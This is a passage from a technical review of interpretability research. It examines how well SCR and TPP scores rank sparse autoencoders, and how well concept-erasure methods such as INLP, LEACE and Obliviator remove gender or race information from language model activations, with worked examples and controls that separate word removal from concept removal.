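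Chanin takes the decline to imply the absurd conclusion that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The trend doesn't support that conclusion, because the analysis left out the untrained SAEs.

The scores may also correctly measure something that gets worse. If features keep splitting during training, SCR with ten latents would fall. Splitting explains the decline with 500 latents less convincingly, because a set that large can include many fragments of a feature. Damage to the attribute that the probe should keep is a more likely cause there.

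Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained from three random starting points. For both SCR and TPP with ten latents, a different variant won from each starting point. That would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random, so it's only weak evidence that the scores are noisy. But the choice of variant explained only about a tenth of the variation in either score, and the rest was noise from training and from the choice of checkpoint. The variants may also separate concepts about equally well, in which case even a good score wouldn't consistently favor one. Either way, one SCR or TPP run isn't enough to choose between SAEs this similar.

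### Comparing the scores with the truth

For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of SCR and TPP. For SCR, two features from different trees represent profession and gender, and the biased probe is trained only on samples with both features or neither. For TPP, four children of the same parent represent four professions.

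The table shows rank correlations between each score and how well the SAEs' directions match the true ones. A correlation of +1 means the score ranks the SAEs correctly, −1 means it reverses the correct order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Score | 10 latents ablated | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
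| TPP, rare features | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

SCR does fairly well when it ablates ten latents, but it ranks better SAEs lower when it ablates 500. Chanin gives no reason for the reversal, but the size of the dictionary may explain it. In these SAEs, 500 latents are 12% of the dictionary, compared with less than 1% in the Gemma Scope SAE. A good SAE represents the "gender" feature with only one or two latents, so most of the other ablations can only do harm. A poor SAE spreads the feature over many latents, so ablating more of them improves its score.

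With ten latents, TPP has no correlation with quality for the 4,096 most common features, which the SAEs should have learned. The correlation is higher for the rare features, which were meant as a negative control because the SAEs have too few latents to represent them. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to latents that mix common and rare features. When quality is measured by F1 instead, TPP's correlation for common features is negative at all three settings, between −0.49 and −0.69.

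### Why a perfect SAE can lose

Chanin also scored a perfect SAE, whose latents exactly match the 4,096 most common features in direction and activation. It scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with ten latents.

The audit doesn't explain this result, but it could happen in the following way. Let T be the feature the probe should detect and S the spurious one, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. Suppose training on samples with both features or neither gives a probe with the score 2T + 3S − 2.5, where a positive score means "T is present".

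| Sample | Before ablation | S removed completely | S half removed | S set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and S | 2.5 (right) | −0.5 (wrong) | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |
| T only | −0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| S only | 0.5 (wrong) | −2.5 (right) | −1 (right) | −1 (right) |
| Neither | −2.5 (right) | −2.5 (right) | −2.5 (right) | −1 (right) |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

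Removing all of S lowers the probe's scores, but the cut-off stays at 2.5 because SCR doesn't retrain the probe. The probe then outputs "absent" every time. If the oracle probe is 100% accurate, SCR is 0 for this complete removal and 0.5 for an SAE that removes only half of S. Setting S to its average over the balanced set, instead of zero, gives an SCR of 1.

If this is what happened, the result is weaker evidence about biographies than it seems, because biographies contain cues for both genders. "She" raises the probe's score and "he" lowers it, so zeroing the latents for both leaves the cut-off roughly in the middle. Mean ablation or an adjusted cut-off would show how much of the perfect SAE's low rank comes from this effect.

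### Shuffled and random SAEs

As further controls, Chanin damaged a real Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. One version kept the latents' activations but shuffled their directions. The other had random weights but about as many active latents per token as the original.

SCR with ten latents fell from 0.208 to −0.002 in both cases, so it clearly detected the damage. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004 in one case and 0.002 in the other. This drop is less convincing because the original score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

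The probes that use only a few latents, the measure Chanin trusts most, had an accuracy of 88.1% with and without the shuffling, because they use only the latents' activations. This insensitivity is a serious gap for concept removal, because ablating a latent that points the wrong way removes the wrong thing, however well the latent detects the concept.

### Whether to drop both scores

Neither score passes all three tests at any setting in the tables above. SCR with ten latents tracks true quality but falls during the training of some SAEs. TPP with ten latents rises during training but doesn't track quality. With 500 latents, TPP tracks the quality of the directions but falls during training.

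The case against SCR with ten latents, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, is weaker than the case against the rest. Its correlation of +0.65 is within the range of +0.49 to +0.87 for the artificial probing tests with 16 latents on features the SAEs should have learned. Chanin objects that SCR's correlation changed from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic model. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five SAEs has a standard deviation of 0.5 when the score and quality are unrelated.

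TPP also looks better on all three variants, where its correlation with quality for common features was between +0.65 and +0.77, though these figures include the perfect SAE and the damaged ones, which are easy to rank.

Chanin also acknowledges that the tests of training trends and of true quality rely on one language model, Gemma-2-2B, and that the true features come from one synthetic design. Only the repeat runs covered several model families.

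The audit justifies no longer using either score to rank similar SAEs, particularly from single runs. But dropping both scores altogether would leave RAVEL as the only one of the six measures that checks whether a latent's direction is right, and the SAEBench version of RAVEL works only with Gemma-2-2B. SCR can still show whether ablation changes what a probe relies on, if it is run repeatedly with about ten latents and compared with a shuffled SAE.

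### How well do random SAEs score?

Karvonen and colleagues noticed in 2024 that an untrained SAE did relatively well on TPP when no language model filtered the latents. They attribute this to the SAE's density, since about 9,000 of its latents were active at once, while an activation in Gemma-2-2B has only 2,304 dimensions.

With so many random directions in use, some will point in roughly the same direction as the probe by chance. TPP selects those, and ablating them together has much the same effect as projecting out the probe's direction. The random SAE in Chanin's audit was as sparse as a trained one and scored almost zero, so a random baseline needs the same sparsity as the SAE under test. The filter also matters, because SAEBench leaves it out.

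*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested partly random SAEs more systematically. Some had directions fixed at random values. In others, the weights that determine when each latent is active stayed random. In a third kind, the "soft-frozen" SAE, directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

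On Gemma-2-2B, the best of these baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the latents, 0.69 against 0.72 for a probe that uses one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The RAVEL result comes from the soft-frozen SAE, whose directions start out random but can change during training. With fixed random directions, the score was only about 0.56. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 random starting points having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a latent doesn't need to start near a feature to learn something about it. If r is its starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to r, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint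 and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. The soft-frozen SAE also learns, without constraint, when each latent should be active.

Fully trained SAEs were also significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons on probing and RAVEL. The baselines show that a good score requires much less learning than researchers had assumed, not that SAEs learn nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran SynthSAEBench and found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features worst of the four designs they tested. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who created the benchmark, had found them best of five. The two teams used different training settings and somewhat different measures of recovery, so knowing the true features doesn't settle which design is better.

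The study didn't include SCR or TPP. It recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data and report them on the same measures. Extending the comparison to SCR would show how much of the SCR score an SAE can get with directions it has barely learned. This would be feasible, since each SAE took about 12 hours on one graphics card.

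## What information remains after removal

SCR reuses the probe trained before the ablation, so it can't show whether a new probe could still predict gender from the edited activations. A leakage test trains a new probe on those activations and measures its accuracy on texts that weren't used to fit the edit or train the probe.

A probe's accuracy after removal means little without the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. In Bias in Bios this rate is 53.7%, the share of subjects who are men. For race, it is about 50% in DIAL-Mention and 63% in DIAL-Sentiment, so a probe with 63% accuracy is no better than this baseline on DIAL-Sentiment but about 13 points above it on DIAL-Mention. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) averages the accuracies on the two classes, doubles the average and subtracts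 1. Guessing then scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, whatever the class sizes.

A probe score far below the majority rate also suggests that information about the concept remains. If a probe is right only 30% of the time on balanced data, reversing its answers makes it right 70% of the time. Avitan and Goldberg therefore judge an erasure by how far the probe's score is from the majority rate in either direction.

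### From repeated projection to a single step

INLP uses the leakage test as its stopping rule and keeps projecting until a new linear probe can't beat the majority rate. For a concept with two values, each round removes one direction. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that one round is rarely enough, because several directions can each partly predict the same concept.

One round can be enough if the direction is better chosen. Suppose the two activations from the earlier example, (3, 1) and (1, −0.5), are the averages for women's and men's biographies. Their difference is (2, 1.5), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. Projecting out this direction moves both averages to (0.6, −0.8), whereas projecting out the probe's direction left them apart, at (1.44, −1.08) and (0.88, −0.66).

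*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) calls this Mean Projection. In its tests on word embeddings, one such projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less. When *LEACE* compared methods for removing part-of-speech information from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, while the LEACE method deleted 17. Even after those 20 rounds, a probe predicted part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one would.

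### Why zero covariance defeats linear probes

A theorem in *LEACE* explains why the averages matter so much. Let the label z be 1 for women and 0 for men, let p be the share of women, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of women's and men's biographies. Writing E for an average over all biographies, the covariance between activation and label is

Cov(x, z) = E[xz] − E[x]E[z] = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

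It is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average activation.

Now take any linear probe, with score s = w·x + b. Training minimises an average loss L(s, z), and the usual losses are convex in s, which means that the average loss over several scores is never less than the loss at their average. Replacing every score in a group with the group's average score therefore can't raise the loss. These average scores are w·μ₁ + b for women and w·μ₀ + b for men. If μ₁ = μ₀, both are the same number c, so

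loss of the probe ≥ p L(c, 1) + (1 − p) L(c, 0).

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every biography the score c. No linear probe can have a lower loss than one that ignores the activation.

Conversely, a probe trained with the standard log loss learns something if the covariance between x and z isn't zero. The best constant probe gives everyone the probability p of being a woman. At w = 0, the slope of its loss with respect to w is the average of (p − z)x, which equals −Cov(x, z). Moving w slightly in the direction of the covariance therefore lowers the loss.

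Any linear edit that maps the difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀ to zero meets the condition. LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least on average. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

x' = x − δ × [δ·Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δ·Σ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the overall average and Σ is the matrix of covariances between the numbers in an activation. Like Mean Projection, LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ, but it takes account of how the numbers vary together when it decides how much to subtract.

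On BERT activations for Bias in Bios, LEACE reduced a linear gender probe's accuracy to chance, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gender gap in true positive rates, combined across professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the linear profession classifier to the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement even though no linear probe could learn gender from those activations.

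### What linear removal leaves behind

Groups with equal averages can still differ. Suppose an activation has two numbers and these four combinations are equally common:

| First number | Second number | Product | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Woman |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | Man |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Man |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | Woman |

Suppose two numbers, each 1 or −1, represent each person, and their product gives the person's gender. If all four combinations are equally common, women and men both average (0, 0), so the covariance between the numbers and gender is zero and LEACE changes nothing. A linear probe trained with log loss learns zero weights, but a small neural network can easily learn this pattern, known as XOR. A straight line chosen for accuracy can also get three of the four combinations right. This doesn't contradict LEACE's theorem, which covers only convex losses, because accuracy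 is not a convex loss.

If the first number stands for profession, with 1 for professors and −1 for nurses, a linear probe would predict gender perfectly from the second number among professors alone. The same is true among nurses, with the sign reversed. LEACE equalises the averages for women and men overall but not within each profession, which probably explains how the gap could return.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) measured this kind of leakage in four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It reports AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random photo with the attribute higher than a random photo without it, so 0.5 means guessing. After LEACE, a linear probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5 on the photos used to fit the edit and 0.538 to 0.554 on new photos. A small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903 on new photos. LEACE left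 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage, which is what a probe can recover about one attribute when the other is held fixed.

### When the concept and the target are correlated

INLP assumes that a probe trained to detect gender will respond to gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this assumption can fail even when the activations contain a perfect signal of gender.

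The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. In the following example, the first number represents profession (positive for nurses) and the second represents gender (positive for women).

| Group | Activation | Distance from boundary, gender-only probe | Distance from boundary, mixed probe | Activation after removing the mixed probe's direction |
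|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.34 | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Male professors | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.34 | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| Female professors | (−1, 2) | 2 | 1.34 | (−1.6, 0.8) |
| Male nurses | (1, −2) | 2 | 1.34 | (1.6, −0.8) |

A probe that uses only the second number classifies everyone correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe with weights proportional to (1, 2) also classifies everyone correctly, but its margin is 1.34, so training favors it. Its margin is larger because profession predicts gender among the examples nearest the boundary, the female nurses and male professors.

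Projecting out the mixed direction makes an unbiased classifier biased. A profession classifier that used only the first number gave all nurses a score of 1. After the projection, female nurses score 0.4 and male nurses score 1.6. A woman whose biography gives weaker evidence of nursing, such as (0.4, 1), scores −0.08, and the classifier classifies her as a professor. A man with the same evidence, (0.4, −2), scores 1.12.

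Gender can still be predicted after the projection. If 90% of the biographies belong to female nurses and male professors, a new probe that predicts "woman" whenever the first number is positive is 90% accurate. INLP then removes that direction too, which in two dimensions erases all remaining information, including profession.

Mean Projection and LEACE have the same problem. With the same 90%, women average (0.8, 1.1) and men (−0.8, −1.1), so the difference between the averages includes profession. An edit that hides gender from every linear probe has to remove the profession difference too, because profession predicts gender in this data. With balanced groups, the averages are (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5), and the edit changes only the gender number.

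Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on four datasets:

| Dataset | Target | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment of a tweet | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Whether a sentence contains a number word | Sentence length |

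The first experiments used "clean" classifiers, trained on texts in which the concept had only one value, such as sentences without negation. A sound removal method should leave these classifiers unchanged. Later experiments varied κ, the share of texts in which the concept and target labels agree, from 0.5 (no correlation) upwards.

On Synthetic-Text, INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier to chance accuracy at every level of correlation (κ), sooner when the correlation was high. It did the same on MultiNLI at every κ above 0.5, and on the two Twitter datasets accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early could leave the classifier more sensitive to the concept being removed. With κ at 0.8 on Synthetic-Text, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more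 than before INLP began.

Adversarial removal trains a network to do its task while making a concept probe fail. On MultiNLI, it reduced the network's reliance on negation but did not eliminate it. On the Twitter datasets, it did not significantly reduce reliance on the concept. It also made a clean MultiNLI classifier start using negation.

These results weaken the reasoning behind Amnesic Probing, which treats a drop in performance after INLP as a sign that the model used the concept. Here, performance also dropped in classifiers that didn't use the concept. Removing the same number of random directions is not a sufficient control, because random directions have no particular connection to the target.

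The correlation also changes the baseline for a leakage test. If sentiment matches race in 80% of the test tweets, a probe can be 80% accurate by detecting sentiment alone, even if the method removed everything else about race. In the adversarial experiments on MultiNLI, probe accuracy stopped falling at a level that depended on κ. Reaching that level doesn't prove that the concept was removed, because a probe can be equally accurate on a network that still encodes it.

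Kumar and colleagues therefore propose measuring use directly, on the minority groups where the correlation fails. Their spuriousness score is

ψ = |1 − A/A*|,

where A is the classifier's accuracy on those groups and A* is a clean classifier's. If a clean classifier gets 90% of male nurses and female professors right and the edited one gets 60%, ψ is 0.33.

### Curves of utility against leakage

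In the XOR example, neither number covaries with gender but their product does, which suggests a stronger condition than zero covariance. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) adds up squared covariances between functions of the activation and functions of the label, over a very large family of smooth functions. With a suitable family, HSIC is zero only if the activation and label are independent, in which case no probe can predict the label from the activation better than chance.

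Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a small network to rewrite the activations so that their statistical dependence on the concept, measured by HSIC, falls. The objective also rewards dependence on the original activations and, in the supervised version, on the target labels. Training runs in several rounds, and the researchers measure utility (accuracy on the target) and leakage after each one. The resulting curve of utility against leakage makes comparisons fairer, because a single point depends on when someone decided to stop. Avitan and Goldberg similarly limit how much accuracy each method may lose on a control concept, then compare leakage within that limit.

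Obliviator brought leakage close to the majority-class rate on Bias in Bios and both DIAL tasks. When BERT was fine-tuned on the target task and target labels were available, the best earlier method left leakage 14 points above that rate on Bias in Bios, 13 on DIAL-Sentiment and 12 on DIAL-Mention. With unmodified BERT and no target labels, the gaps were 8, 9 and 12 points.

Akbari and colleagues also varied the racial skew in DIAL-Sentiment. The table shows sentiment accuracy at two levels of leakage:

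| Racial skew | No removal | Race probe at 65% | Race probe at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60/40 | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70/30 | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80/20 | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

On balanced tweets, hiding race cost less than one point of sentiment accuracy. At 80/20 it cost almost 15.

Much of this loss was unavoidable if the test tweets had the same skew. At 80/20, a sentiment classifier with accuracy a also predicts race with accuracy 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a), provided its errors don't depend on race. For a = 57.8%, that is 54.7%. At 70/30, the same calculation gives 55.1%. Obliviator had therefore kept about as much sentiment information as a race accuracy of 55% allows, which shows that a steep curve on skewed data can reflect the data more than the method.

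### Keeping everything except the concept

Simai and colleagues (October 2026) preserve the rest of the activation differently. An encoder compresses the activation to 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds it from those numbers and the gender label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder can drop gender information without harming the reconstruction, but it has to keep everything else. An HSIC penalty removes the gender information that remains in the 512 numbers.

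On Bias in Bios, they compared profession accuracy with Obliviator's at similar levels of leakage:

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | About 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | About 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-7B | About 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | About 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The new method used no profession labels, while Obliviator's ranges include results from versions with and without them. The gains are large, although the published results are from the best of five training runs for each method.

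According to the accompanying theorem, perfect reconstruction and independence from gender would preserve all the other information. The theorem assumes that the other information is itself independent of gender, which isn't true of these biographies, where women make up 14.6% of the surgeons, for example. If the edited activations were independent of gender, any classifier using them would assign "surgeon" to women and men at equal rates, so it would misclassify some biographies. Akbari and colleagues suggest, based on Obliviator's good results on DeepSeek, that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a link in the real world. That can be only partly right, because the professions' sex ratios differ whichever model is used.

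### How hard to look

Measured leakage depends on the probe. Akbari and colleagues report the highest accuracy from ten attempts, three with neural networks and seven with support vector machines, which can fit very irregular boundaries. In one simplified version of their method, the neural networks did no better than chance, while a support vector machine reached about 80%. The neural networks matched that accuracy after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had been present before, but the networks had failed to learn it.

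Simai and colleagues tried three further kinds of probe, which recovered gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy on Bias in Bios and race with 52.9% to 57.3% accuracy on DIAL-Mention, where guessing gives 50.1%. They also tested without a probe whether the DIAL activations depended on race, by checking whether HSIC was higher with the real race labels than with shuffled ones. The test found no dependence in any of 20 samples of 1,000 DIAL-Mention tweets but found some in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000, so the method had left some information about race that was too weak to detect in the smaller samples.

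An ordinary leakage test can also greatly underestimate how much information someone who knows the edit can recover. MiMiC, an older method, shifts and rescales one group's activations until their average and covariances match another group's. Simai and colleagues used it to hide whether a prompt was toxic, and the accuracy of newly trained probes fell from 86.8% to 71.3%, where chance is 50%. But MiMiC's formula is reversible, and after the researchers undid the edit, probes reached 84.9%.

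### Suppressed features that remain recoverable

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies a network small enough to trace each feature. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. In the main experiments, two features, A and B, point in opposite directions along the same axis. To reconstruct B, the network computes a score, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The researchers then trained the network to stop reconstructing B.

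When only the output layer could change, B's output became useless for detecting B, with an AUROC of 0.505. Restoring the old bias, a single number, raised the average AUROC to 0.815 across 100 networks. Recovery was incomplete. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected 35.5% of inputs containing B.

The information had to survive in this experiment because the researchers had fixed the layer that encodes it. They learned how small a change could make it usable again. A control shows why a recovery test needs inputs without the feature. Taking the absolute value of B's score also made the output larger, but the AUROC was 0.159 because the output now responded more strongly to A than to B.

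When the encoding layer could change too, restoring the bias no longer helped. A linear probe's score on the compressed numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511, so the network would have passed a linear leakage test. But a probe built from decision trees still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before the suppression. Adding noise equal to 10% of the activations' usual size lowered this second probe's score to 0.502. Some information about B survived, but the signal was so weak that a real network might not be able to use it.

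Samanta and colleagues also applied LEACE to the networks with the fixed encoding layer. This lowered the AUROC for B to 0.502 but raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.044, because A uses the same axis. Suppressing B only at the output removed less information about B but didn't change the error on A.

### What low and high leakage imply

Low leakage on one dataset may mean only that an edit neutralised the words that most obviously reveal the concept there. The best earlier methods in the Obliviator comparison left gender accuracy on Bias in Bios at roughly 62% to 68%, close to what De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers reached on biographies scrubbed of explicit gender words. The comparison is rough because the models and the mix of occupations differ, but it suggests that word deletion alone could account for most of the fall from 99%.

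A probe can score near the majority rate even when a cue remains intact. Suppose 1% of biographies mention giving birth, and an edit removes every sign of gender except this one. Always answering "man" gives 53.7% accuracy but is wrong for all of these biographies. A probe that detects the cue gets them right, which raises accuracy by only one point, to 54.7%. Simai and colleagues report 54.67% at their chosen setting. This score doesn't rule out that such a cue survived, though it doesn't show that one did.

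Every labelled biography contains a gendered pronoun, so an edit could make gender undetectable throughout the dataset but leave it detectable in a text like the one about the nurse with twins.

High leakage doesn't show that a model uses the information. Elazar and Goldberg counted adversarial removal as a failure because new probes could still detect race in the activations. Kumar and colleagues object that the classifier may have ignored that information. Determining whether the classifier used it requires a measure of behaviour, such as Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score or the effect of a precise removal.

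*LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models and measured how well they then predicted text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model was evidently using the information. An older and less precise method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), raised the loss to 3.24. Using SAL alone would therefore have greatly exaggerated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

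One experiment erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. The damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, although linear probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers. A model may therefore depend on a concept most in layers other than those where a probe detects it best.

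## Controls that show whether words or concepts were removed

Researchers can add four controls to almost any dataset to help tell whether an edit removed a concept or only the words that usually express it.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| A probe on embeddings alone | Single words were enough to pass the test |
| Testing on text without the telltale words | The edit affected only those words |
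| Fitting on some expressions and testing on others | The edit covers only the expressions it was fitted on |
| Ablating random latents of matched size | Any edit of that size would have had the same effect |

### Probes on embeddings alone

An embedding-only probe predicts the concept from the average of a text's token embeddings, which makes it a bag-of-words classifier. If this probe does as well as one trained on a later layer, a method can pass the test by removing only information about which words appear.

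Even an abstract concept can be detectable from the words alone. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a probe on Llama-3-8B's averaged token embeddings detected "ambition" with 87% accuracy. A probe on only the last token's embedding was close to 50% accurate, as expected from a single word. The control therefore has to average over all tokens, or it will make a dataset look harder than it is.

Comparing a probe with a bag-of-words baseline is more informative on texts with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict three properties of what a user's query requires. On ordinary queries, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94% of the time, compared with 83% for the bag of words. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probe fell to 60% and the bag of words to 39%. The model's activations therefore contained information that the bag of words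 missed, but the probe's drop in accuracy suggests that it relied partly on wording.

For probes that classify individual words, *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) assigns each word a random part of speech, keeps that label the same wherever the word occurs, and retrains the probe on the random labels. A probe that only memorises words should do as well on the random labels as on the real ones.

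### Scrubbed text and held-out expressions

A removal method fitted on ordinary biographies can be tested on scrubbed ones, from which explicitly gendered words have been deleted. If a new probe predicts gender from the scrubbed text with 66% accuracy before the removal and 65% after it, the method has removed almost nothing except the effect of the deleted words, however well it worked on the full text.

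A stricter test of concept-level removal uses different expressions of the concept for fitting and testing. For example, we could fit the edit on biographies that show gender through pronouns and measure leakage on biographies that show it through family roles or childbirth. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) uses separate texts to fit the edit, train the new probe and test it, but separate texts can still share words. If we split biographies at random, "she" will appear in all three sets.

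*OPSD-Erase* (2026) applies this idea to image generators. It fits the erasure of a concept such as "cat" on fixed prompt templates, then tests it on new wordings. If the model supports Chinese, half of these are in Chinese. The English prompts, such as "I spotted a cat near a window", still contain "cat", so they test only whether the erasure depends on the surrounding words. The Chinese prompts are a better test because they replace the word, though they still name the animal instead of describing it.

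### A crossed design

These tests use texts that have the concept but lack the telltale words. The opposite case, a telltale word without the concept, is less common, so researchers usually have to write it. Quotation and negation are two ways to do so. "Nobody could call this great" contains a positive word but no praise. For gender, with "she" as the only telltale word, a set of four biographies could look like this:

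| | "She" present | "She" absent |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | A nurse since 1998 and author of "Night Shift", she gave birth to twins in 2004. | A nurse since 1998 and author of "Night Shift", who gave birth to twins in 2004. |
| Man | A nurse since 1998 and author of "She Called at Night", who fathered twins in 2004. | A nurse since 1998 and author of "Night Shift", who fathered twins in 2004. |

Each biography has a quoted title, so quotation marks don't indicate which cell it belongs to. A real test would need hundreds of these sets with many different clues, because an edit could also cancel "gave birth" and "fathered".

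Suppose we apply an edit, train a new gender probe on ordinary biographies edited in the same way, and run the probe on all four cells. The table shows illustrative percentages of texts that the probe labels "woman".

| Edit | Woman, "she" | Woman, no "she" | Man, "she" | Man, no "she" | Word effect | Concept effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 35 | 65 | 5 | 60 | 30 |
| Word deletion | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
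| Surface-level removal | 80 | 75 | 30 | 25 | 5 | 50 |
| Removal of context clues only | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| Concept-level removal | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The word effect is the average of the two columns with "she" minus the average of the two without it. Before any edit, that is (95 + 65)/2 − (35 + 5)/2 = 60 points. The concept effect is the average for women minus the average for men, or (95 + 35)/2 − (65 + 5)/2 = 30 points.

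Word deletion eliminates the word effect, but the concept effect grows because the new probe has to rely on the other clues. Surface-level removal gives almost the same result, though a small word effect may remain if attention has already copied information from "she" to other tokens. Only concept-level removal makes the probe's prediction independent of both the word and the subject's gender.

Most ordinary biographies belong to the first and last cells. On those two cells alone, word deletion lowers the probe's accuracy from 95% to 75%, so it appears to work even though the concept effect has grown.

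Average accuracy over all four cells can also mislead. If an edit removes the context clues but leaves "she" intact, the average is 50%, the same as after concept-level removal, yet the probe would still classify 95% of ordinary biographies correctly. Evaluations therefore need to report the two effects separately.

Negated examples are useful only if the model represents the negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found an SAE latent for negation in each of three models. The one in Gemma-3-4B is active on the negation word, the one in Llama-3.1-8B on tokens in the negated context, and the one in Qwen3.5-9B on both. So in at least the last two models, information about the negation reaches the words it applies to.

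Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as the concept. If the goal is to remove every reference to women, not just the subject's gender, "She Called at Night" belongs with the texts that contain the concept.

### Word form and meaning in neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used a crossed design to study neurons. They took 407 words with several senses and compared activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, "bank" in two different senses produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. They measured the contribution of word form as

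R = (same word only − same meaning only)/(both − neither),

where each term is an average similarity. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth.

Ait Hou and Hwa also calculated R from embeddings alone and got 0.71 to 0.88. They conclude that the neurons don't merely inherit the effect of word form from the embeddings. By their own criterion, this conclusion would require R to be higher in the neurons than in the embeddings, but GPT-2's values are mostly lower. The results fit a simpler account, in which word form enters with the embedding and matters less as the layers add context.

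They also report that 18 to 36% of the active SAE latents respond about equally to both senses of a word, and they interpret these as encoding word form. But their main example is active for 232 different words and on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't be a detector for any particular word. The 18 to 36% figure probably overstates how many latents are tied to words.

### Do SAE latents respond to words or to concepts?

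The strongest test so far concerns reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, they selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They tested these latents with texts like those in the two mixed cells of the crossed design.

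To test the word without the concept, they inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents in each combination became more active. This count is lenient because it includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and uses whichever insertion method worked best. In the 14 combinations in the main results, 23 to 66 of the 100 latents showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

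Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test 248 of the remaining latents. For each latent, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what activated it, then wrote non-reasoning text that fit the hypothesis and paraphrased the reasoning texts that had activated the latent most. The non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it raised the latent's activation above half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if it kept the activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 latents passed. Many responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down".

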